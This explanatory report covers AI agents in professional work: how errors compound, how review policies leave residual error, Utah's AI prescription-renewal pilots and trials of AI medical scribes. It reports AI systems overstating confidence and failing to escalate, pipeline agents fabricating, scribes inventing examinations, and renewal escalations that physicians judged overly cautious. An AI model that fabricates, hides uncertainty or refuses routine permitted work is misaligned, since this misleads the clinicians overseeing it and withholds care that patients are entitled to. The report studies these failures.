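# AI agents as digital workers in healthcare, education and finance: reliability, oversight and accountability

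## What a digital worker is and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can use software tools to change records, send messages or place orders. In the mid-2020s hospitals, schools and banks began to give these agents, and simpler AI systems, work that trained staff had done, such as renewing prescriptions, writing up consultations, marking tests and answering customers. A digital worker is an AI system that has a recurring professional task inside an organisation, access to the organisation's data and some permission to act. It holds no professional licence that could be revoked, so somebody else has to find its mistakes and answer for them. That could be the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to work), the vendor that built it, or the employee whose name is on the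 paperwork, and it is often unclear which.

Four features describe a digital worker well enough to discuss its risks: its task, the data it can read, the actions it may take, and the person who signs for the result. An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note. It reads the audio and perhaps the patient's record, and it can save the draft but can't file it. The doctor signs the note. A bank's agent that refunds disputed fees reads account histories and moves money, and quite possibly nobody in particular signs for any one refund. Both systems could use the same language model, but a bad draft takes the doctor a minute to fix if she notices it, while a bad refund has left the bank before anybody looks.

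Managers who buy these systems use the term in much the same way. SSON's *Digital Colleagues and the Future of Work*, a trade report on a June 2026 conference, relays a Google speaker's advice to think of an agent as a digital worker and no longer as automation. Other speakers wanted each agent to have a defined role, access permissions, a log of its actions and a way to pass problems to a person. The report states firmly that humans remain accountable, but it leaves each company to decide which human.

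### The word "agentic"

Vendors often call their products "agentic", a much less informative term. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in the United States who build, install or use AI in healthcare what an agentic system was. Developers named planning, memory and the use of tools. Clinicians and the people who integrate such systems into hospitals described something narrower, closer to automating a workflow with fixed steps. One physician had heard the word used both for systems that act in the world and for teams of specialised algorithms. A professor of medicine called it "kind of a buzzword", and an ethics and policy fellow wouldn't apply it to most current products because they are good at only one task.

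Aránguiz Dias and colleagues held interviews between August and December 2025, and nearly all the interviewees said that the systems in use work under constant human oversight. The researchers conclude that fully autonomous AI doesn't exist in clinical care, but Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI puts that conclusion in some doubt.

The loose vocabulary matters once something goes wrong. A hospital can point to marketing that promised autonomy, the developer can reply that it sold a tool, and the clinician is liable whether or not she followed the advice. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe responsibility spread over so many parties that in effect none of them holds it. They infer this from what participants told them, not from tracing an actual failure through a hospital. Their sample also leans towards academic centres and technology companies, and asking 20 people to define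 a word is likely to produce many different definitions, as the researchers more or less admit. Still, their proposed remedy is modest. They would require vendors to disclose how much autonomy a system is designed to have, as opposed to how much the marketing suggests. A plain statement of the four features would provide most of that information.

### Three forms of review, and escalation

In review before release, a person approves each output before it takes effect, as the doctor does with the scribe's draft. In review after release, a person checks outputs once they have taken effect. In sampled review, a person checks only a stated share of the outputs, say one in ten, either before or after release. Writers on medical AI often use older terms. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes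 part in the decision, from a human "on the loop", who supervises. These terms only roughly match review before and after release, since a supervisor on the loop may never open a given case.

Review after release is cheaper and faster, but it may find errors too late to prevent harm. The delay matters more when nobody can undo the action. A professor of medicine in the interview study thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit allows a correction, but unacceptable in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible.

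Another option is escalation, in which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. This lets people spend their time only on the hard cases, provided those are the cases the system passes on. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite tests in which high-performing medical models often overstated their confidence, or failed to escalate to a clinician when they were uncertain. If a deployer relies on escalation alone, nobody will see the errors in cases the system doesn't pass on.

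### Capability and reliability

How much review a task needs depends on how often the system fails at it. The figures that make headlines mostly measure capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time, rather than reliability, which is how often it does it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes numbers that show the difference. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the model should succeed four times in five.

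In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 80% horizon was far shorter. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* put it at a little over three hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put it at four. On the same tasks, then, the model's horizon is at least two working days if it needs to succeed half the time, but only about a morning if it needs to succeed four times in five. Even the higher success rate means one task in five goes wrong, which no bank would accept from a clerk.

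Most professional work needs something nearer 99%, and METR gives no 99% horizon. One can get a feel for it from METR's method, which fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a human, h the 50% horizon, and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and the 80% horizon at three to four hours, the curve reaches 99% at somewhere between four and ten minutes. That estimate is unreliable. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, acknowledges that even the 80% figure isn't fully independent of the 50% one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises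 between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, the range that contains the 99% estimate. Still, the tasks an AI can complete clearly get much shorter as the required reliability rises.

Models have improved since May. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to METR's November update, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. But METR's long-running suite consists mainly of software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

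Agents look less reliable in evidence from inside a working organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working alone, completed 46% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 25% for writing some of the code that runs a model. Naam estimates from the same company's data that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, far short of METR's three hours. His figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's staff are not.

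### How errors compound

Long tasks are hard to do reliably partly because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose an agent needs twenty steps to process a loan application, gets each step right 99% of the time, and is no more or less likely to fail at one step after failing at another. The chance that all twenty steps succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Nearly one application in five would contain an error, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy per step. For 95% of applications to be free of errors, each step could fail only about once in 390 attempts.

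An agent may catch and fix its own errors. Real steps also aren't independent, and failures tend to cluster. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If the errors in the loan example cluster in the same few difficult applications, more than 82% of applications will have no errors.

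Other kinds of dependence can increase errors further. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical systems that combine several agents. Each agent rarely made things up when it worked alone, but in a pipeline the agents did so at rates approaching 14%, because earlier errors led later agents to fabricate. A deployer therefore has to test the whole pipeline rather than just multiply the vendor's figures for each agent.

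### What review leaves behind

Residual error is the share of cases in which an error remains after whatever review takes place. Let e be the agent's error rate, r the share of cases that people review at random, and d the share of the errors in those cases that they catch. Random choice puts a share r of the errors in front of a reviewer, who catches a share d of them and, one hopes, corrects them. This leaves:

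residual error = e × (1 − r × d)

If an agent handles 1,000 cases with an error rate (e) of 5%, it makes 50 errors. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see (d), a reviewer who checks a random 100 cases will on average see 5 errors and catch 3, leaving 47. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 will catch 30 and leave 20. Full review takes ten times the labour and still misses two errors in five, because reviewers get tired and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should correct it.

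Now suppose that half the errors are in the tenth of cases that people review, perhaps because those cases have unusual features. The same 100 reviewed cases then contain 25 errors, and the reviewer catches 15, which leaves 35 overall. A reviewer would have to check 500 randomly chosen cases to catch as many.

| Which of the 1,000 cases people review | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors left |
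|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A random tenth | 100 | 5 | 3 | 47 |
| A tenth that holds half the errors | 100 | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

A good deal therefore hangs on the oversight policy, the rule that decides which cases a person sees, and when.

Reviewing a random tenth looks nearly useless in the table, but it can also be used to estimate the error rate, e. That estimate is misleading unless somebody also knows d. The reviewer who found 3 errors in 100 cases would report an error rate of 3%, when the true rate is 5%. The reviewer of the hand-picked tenth would report 15%. Many deployers instead publish an agreement rate, the share of the system's decisions that a human reviewer would also have made. If the reviewer and the system make the same mistake, that mistake counts as a success.

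The formula also counts all errors equally. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues mention a test of web agents that gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. When review comes after release, all 50 errors take effect first, and the 47 in the table is the number that remain after review.

### When no harm has turned up

Serious harm is rarer than error, and a deployer will often be able to report that it has seen none. That record is more reassuring the more cases it covers. After n independent cases with no harm, one can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly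 −3.

A hundred cases without harm are therefore compatible with a harm rate of 3%, and a thousand with a rate of 0.3%. At 0.3%, a system that handles 100,000 cases a year would harm 300 patients or customers. To support a claim of less than one harm in 10,000 cases, a deployer would need about 30,000 cases without harm.

The 3/n limit holds only if someone would have noticed any harm. If reviewers catch only 60% of harmful outputs, the limit rises to 5/n. Either limit applies only if future cases resemble past ones, and they may not if a pilot took only simple patients or the vendor has since replaced the underlying model.

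## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In Utah, a patient who has run out of refills can ask an AI system to renew the prescription. The system belongs to Doctronic, which also runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the programme in January as the first state-approved one in the country in which an AI system can legally take part in renewal decisions. The programme had been running since December, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal.

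Normally only a licensed clinician may authorise a renewal. Utah made an exception for Doctronic through a regulatory sandbox, in which a state suspends a rule for one company for a limited time and collects evidence on whether the rule should change. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, any waiver must also be signed by the agency that regulates the field, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one product and one set of tasks for at most a year, and the Office may extend it twice. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists earlier agreements with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers, and with Dentacor, which helps to diagnose dental conditions.

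### One request through the system

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. All the parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in the title. Doctronic's proposal, attached to the agreement, describes how a request moves through the system.

For example, a woman with high blood pressure who has used up her lisinopril refills opens a free account. An outside firm such as CLEAR or ID.me confirms her identity, partly to prevent her from getting extra refills through multiple accounts. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the system reads the drug, dose and prescribing details and checks that the name on the label is hers. If the system can't read the details or confirm the name, she can't proceed and is given an email address for technical support.

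Next the system queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the system escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise it takes a medical history in eight parts:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and way of taking it
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
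4. new side effects
5. other medicines and supplements that might interact with it
6. recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests she should have had
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

The system compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines. It then either sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to her pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician, for instance because her answers conflict or suggest a complication. She can also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

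The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only the roughly 190 drugs on an agreed list, or formulary, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of refills. These limits remove a lot of risk, but the original list included two widely used anticoagulants, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, prednisone and a range of antidepressants, as well as lower-risk drugs like antihistamines and vitamin D.

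Most of the medical history comes from the patient. In meeting minutes published by the State of Utah, Alan Smith, who chairs the state's Medical Licensing Board, argued that the system's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients leave things out, on purpose or not. If a patient's kidneys have got worse since her last appointment and nobody has told her, she can't tell the system.

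### Three phases of review

In phase one of the agreement, a licensed physician reviews every AI decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

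Some press accounts of phase two don't match the signed text or the state's own account. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company checks only 10% of cases in that phase. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials say clinicians review every prescription soon after its release in phase two, and random sampling begins only in phase three.

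The parties later changed how they count the first 250 prescriptions. According to the Office's FAQ, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately after 250 of its own. Becker's described the per-group rule in January, so the parties may have followed it before they put it in writing. The formulary has at least nine drug classes. If those are the groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has left phase one.

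This is a clear improvement, because a good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence about antidepressants. But the same problem remains within each group. The mental and brain health group includes both sertraline, a common antidepressant, and donepezil, a dementia drug, and very few of the 250 prescriptions could be for donepezil. The unit has also changed from patients to prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may represent far fewer than 250 people.

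The agreement sets no numerical pass marks. The measures for phase one are the share of requests the AI approves, the rate at which physicians agree with it, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. The parties don't state whether a high approval rate counts as good or bad. The pilot needs the Office's approval to leave phase one, so officials could still refuse to let a poor system advance, but outsiders can't check that decision against a standard.

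By phase three, reviewing a sample this small will catch few individual errors. That leaves pharmacists, patients and Doctronic's automated monitoring, which includes a second language model that reviews every conversation, to catch the rest. A pharmacist can spot an unusual dose but probably can't tell that the AI didn't ask about a cough.

### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which Pavelle co-wrote and the company cited in its proposal. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care differs from renewing long-term prescriptions, so the pilot was bound to be more informative.

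In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

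Scaled up to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

| What the AI did | What the physicians concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, the second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| Escalated | The physician agreed | 193 |
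| Escalated | The physician found it overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals matter most because, without review before release, the system would have sent them to a pharmacy even though two physicians in turn declined to endorse them. They would not necessarily have harmed patients, since a doctor may want a blood test that turns out normal. But the AI's overall agreement rate with the first physician, counting escalations as well as renewals, is only about 85%, much less impressive than any of the headline figures.

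The 97% figure is also biased upwards. A second physician could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but neither press account mentions second physicians reviewing renewals that the first had approved. If they had reviewed those and objected to 9%, as the first physicians did overall, another 8% of the recommended renewals would have been in dispute. The second physicians overruled about two thirds of the first physicians' objections, which suggests that many objections were matters of personal preference, or that one of the two doctors was often wrong.

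Utah interprets disagreement between the AI and physicians as ordinary disagreement among doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the Medical Licensing Board report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that holds up, the AI may judge renewals about as well as another physician would with the same information. But the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask an important question, or the patient left something out, the physician would probably miss it too, and the case would count as agreement.

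Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Doctronic needed good results to reach phase two, though the physicians may well have been conscientious. The Office has started an independent review, and the slides list outside validation of the reported data among the changes to the pilot. Neither source gives findings from the review.

Neither press account gives the number of cases, which is a strange omission for a public trial of a new kind of prescriber. Fierce Healthcare does call the sample small. If the pilot had handled 250 requests, about 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the 91% agreement rate would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. A smaller sample would widen that interval.

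Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. This would help patients who waited unnecessarily, but it might also turn some of the 193 justified escalations into renewals, depending on how well the system can tell them from the 87 unnecessary ones. The Office seems aware of this risk. In the data sheet TechTarget quotes, officials welcomed the overcaution and wrote that they weren't rushing to reduce it.

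### What a record without harm would prove

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that, after about three months of use, neither Doctronic nor the public had told the Office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic used a published risk scale to rate disagreements between its AI and its physicians, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". A third-party security test found potential weaknesses under hostile use, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

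If none of 250 patients is harmed, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the true rate of harm is below 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without harm, the limit falls to 0.24%. If the medication groups advance separately, each leaves phase one with its own limit of 1.2%, or a higher one if its 250 prescriptions went to fewer than 250 people.

Even these limits overstate the evidence for the AI's safety. In phase one a physician approves every renewal before it takes effect, so the absence of harm is evidence about the AI and the physician together. Only the 1,000 patients in phase two would test the AI's unreviewed decisions, and the limit for that group is 0.3%. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report only the bad outcomes it becomes aware of, and it may not learn of them all. For example, a patient who collapses at home may go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of Doctronic.

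Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch. The published results therefore show how often physicians accepted the AI's recommendations, but almost nothing about what happens to patients when nobody checks those recommendations first. After three months, the Office's only evidence of benefits was anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages, because it had put off most measures of benefit until later phases.

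### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that refills are not routine paperwork, because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. They warned that a patient who keeps refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

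The state refused the next day. The directors of the Office and of the licensing division replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the proposal before launch and that the AI had to carry out a full assessment each time. They invited the Board to examine the data and future proposals, and suggested in a footnote that the Board should have written its letter in a public meeting.

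The state has the stronger argument on whether to suspend the pilot now. A doctor approves every output in phase one, so suspension would have prevented little harm and ended the collection of evidence. But the Board's letter was mostly about a system that renews prescriptions without a doctor, which is the aim of phases two and three, and the state's main defence no longer applies once phase one ends. The officials did not deny that the Board had heard about the pilot late. They promised to involve the Board more and later set up a joint working group with it.

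Other doctors took the Board's side. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the Board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. The head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, had warned in January that AI without physician input poses serious risks.

### What the system can't see

A more technical dispute concerned medical records. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy filled a prescription but doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. A traditional doctor may have all of these in an electronic health record. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain that record before renewing a prescription.

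The Office first observed that ordinary practice is often no better. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refills from a queue with limited review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah already lets a pharmacist give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. The Office acknowledged that this comparison has limits. A pharmacist meets the customer and may remember her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. But a patient's past records matter most in long-term illness, which is Doctronic's whole business.

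The Office then set out three options. Under Option A, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. Under Option B, Doctronic would have to recommend one of these steps, but a patient could decline both and give a reason. Option C would change nothing. The Office recommended Option B, mainly because a strict rule would shut out patients without a regular doctor, who might benefit most from the service. By one estimate, about 22% of Utah adults have no regular doctor.

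That argument is weaker than it looks, because Option A would have admitted those patients after a free appointment and shut out only people who refused both. The Office's other main argument was that the records would add little, since the formulary already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of what a health record adds, and the formulary includes metformin and several statins. The memorandum also proposes to require laboratory results for some other drugs on the formulary.

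Those proposals responded to specific complaints from members of the pharmacy and medical boards. The members wanted flecainide removed from the list. They said that before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system should ask about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and planned surgery, and send the case to a physician if any answer is yes. They also wanted these patients to see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. They said the system should never renew a short course of steroids on its own, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salt levels, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

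These rules are sensible, but it's a bit alarming that they came five months after launch. Patients had some protection in the meantime, because clinical experts had reviewed the formulary and removed several drugs before the system went live, and physicians were still checking every renewal.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, examined the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum*. TechTarget reports that she found the agreement unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients. The agreement expressly preserves an injured patient's right to sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the state. But the licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for practising without a licence when it renews prescriptions under the agreement.

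Under the agreement, the division also won't pursue the physician named on the prescription for unprofessional conduct if she relies on the AI, does nothing except lend her name and has no direct contact with the patient. A patient might still sue her. The Office's FAQ nevertheless says that a licensed professional carries responsibility and that "the licensing standards that apply to them are untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement's terms for Doctronic's named prescribers.

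In May, the Office found that Doctronic's terms of service stated the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Patients had already agreed to these terms. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the other two.

The state later changed the pilot. Its slides for the Board list revised terms to clarify liability, better access to health records, and clearer procedures for certain drugs. The FAQ confirms that flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, are no longer on the formulary. Companies in the sandbox must now carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or self-insure, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The October 2025 agreement had no insurance clause, although Becker's reports that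 Doctronic had bought such a policy. The only contract changes the FAQ lists are the new way of counting to 250 and the removal of the two drugs, so it's unclear whether the bleeding questions and laboratory checks are now binding.

Doctronic's original 12-month period ended in October 2026. According to the FAQ, the Office has to decide whether to grant an extension.

### The federal regulator

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, and an AI system that decides on prescriptions might well count as one. When the pilot began, the FDA declined to comment and described the matter as outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, said the state would look after its own authority and the FDA would "figure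 out what it's going to figure out".

Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, thought the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later decide that Doctronic needs authorisation. By July it was leaning towards deferring. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, even though federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The agency is also retreating from oversight more widely, and STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), an opinion piece, warned that new FDA guidance could let many generative AI tools for diagnosis and history-taking reach clinics without the agency's vetting.

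Doctronic therefore depends on the FDA continuing to hold back, which could change under new leadership or after a well-publicised death. For now, Utah's agreement is the main check on the system before it reaches patients.

### Later pilots

Utah's later agreements have stricter written terms. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, has to meet pass marks of more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's five-month results would have missed the first mark on either figure, 91% or 97%. August AI has a third pilot for renewals, under the same general rules.

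In October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up whose legal name is Magic Health, went beyond renewals with a system that diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. Adults in Utah pay about $5 a month, answer a medical questionnaire and upload photographs of their faces. The AI scores the severity of the acne and recommends one of eight creams or gels, according to Entrepreneur's *Utah’s Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions*. It may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it must block or escalate some patients, including those who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

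A new diagnosis is harder than a renewal, because no doctor has already decided that the patient needs the drug. But wrongly prescribing a cream usually does less damage than wrongly prescribing a blood thinner, and the patient can stop using the cream. Creams are probably a better place to test an AI prescriber than the drugs on Doctronic's formulary were.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
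|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals, about 190 drugs | Psychiatric renewals | Acne diagnosis and first prescription |
| Review before release | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Review of every case after release | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 cases | Next 400 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% a month | Sampling, and audits after incidents | At least 10% a month |
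| Agreement needed to advance | No number stated | Over 98%, then 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* cites Zaid Fadul, Nolla's medical adviser, as saying that the second stage of the company's pilot covers about 500 patients. The other accounts give 400. Fadul may have been quoting the running total, since NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* says sampling starts at a total of 500 prescriptions.

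Nolla's design fixes a flaw in Doctronic's results by having two physicians approve every early prescription, so the state can measure how often they disagree with each other as well as with the AI. It also sets hard stops, which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that must end the automated process. Missing even one prevents the pilot from advancing, however good the agreement rate is. This rule is useful because an agreement rate alone can't distinguish a dangerous error from a minor disagreement over which cream to use.

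The 95% threshold is less demanding than it sounds. It allows five disagreements over 100 patients, and a system that scored exactly 95 out of 100 could have a true agreement rate from about 89% to 98%. The Office says the standard applies across hundreds of cases, but the first 100 patients can hardly provide that many unless they each receive several prescriptions. Nolla says its system agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time in internal tests. On that figure, the system would start above the threshold.

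Nolla must also report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, while Doctronic's original agreement sets no such deadline. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds that a severe event immediately returns the system to full physician review. However, the Office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) has a slightly narrower clause on lawsuits, preserving remedies for people who are "physically harmed", while Doctronic's covers anyone harmed. This may make no practical difference, since both agreements leave all other law in force unless they expressly waive it.

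Utah is extending the approach to other kinds of care. Expect Fitness may assess patients, screen their symptoms and give them physical therapy exercises through an AI platform. Cybernews mentions a pilot in pelvic-floor therapy and future pilots at two large health systems. In its slides, the state asked the Medical Licensing Board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Outside evaluators approved by the Office will also review new proposals.

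Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it received at the start. Both companies would like to do more. Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs once Doctronic's system has proved safe. Fadul told KSL that he would like Nolla to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Nolla would need the state's consent for either, because its agreement covers only the service in its approved proposal.

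## Medical notes drafted by AI scribes

Ambient AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recordings of consultations, are already in routine use, while Utah's renewal system is still a small trial. About 800 clinicians at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, use one, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. The scribe doesn't decide on treatment, and a clinician is supposed to approve every note, with no later phase in which reviewers step back, as there is in Utah. Patients' safety therefore depends heavily on how well busy doctors proofread.

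### From conversation to signed note

First, software records the speech, separates the speakers and produces a transcript. A language model then uses the transcript to write a note under standard headings such as history, findings and plan. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study of a rollout in England, explains that these tools can also draft referral and discharge letters, and that some enter data directly into the patient's electronic record. Finally, the clinician corrects and signs the note.

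Errors can occur at each step. The software may transcribe a drug name incorrectly, especially if the speaker has an accent it handles badly. It may also confuse the speakers. If a mother mentions her own asthma while describing her son's cough, the note may record the asthma as his.

The language model's note is harder to check than the transcript. A transcript only has to match what people said. The review *For the record* points out that a note also requires judgment about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. A model may drop a remark about chest pain because most of the visit concerned a sore knee. It may also invent things. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of scribes, describes notes of examinations that never took place. Because scribes usually work from sound alone, they also miss anything the doctor saw but didn't mention.

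Omissions are probably the hardest errors for a doctor to catch, because she has to remember what the patient said to notice them, whereas a strange sentence may stand out when she reads the note. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a test for Canadian primary care, all six scribes left something out at least once.

### Two randomised trials

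In late 2025 the journal *NEJM AI* published two randomised trials of scribes. One, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe from the company Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, the Nabla group's time per note fell by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The difference for DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

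The average time saved per note looks modest. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average Nabla user went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the scribe accounts for about 23 seconds of that saving. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the scribe's whole saving came from those visits, it was roughly 80 seconds for each.

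Both groups with scribes also reported less work exhaustion, which is striking for DAX users because they saved almost no time. On a scale from 0 to 4, exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla compared with the control group, although the interval for Nabla just includes zero. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the result.

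The safety evidence is thinner. Physicians used the scribes in about 15,000 visits and reported one mild adverse event. They said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. With no serious harm reported in that many visits, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 1 in 5,000, but only if the physicians would have heard about any harm. Two months is also a short time for an error in a record to hurt someone.

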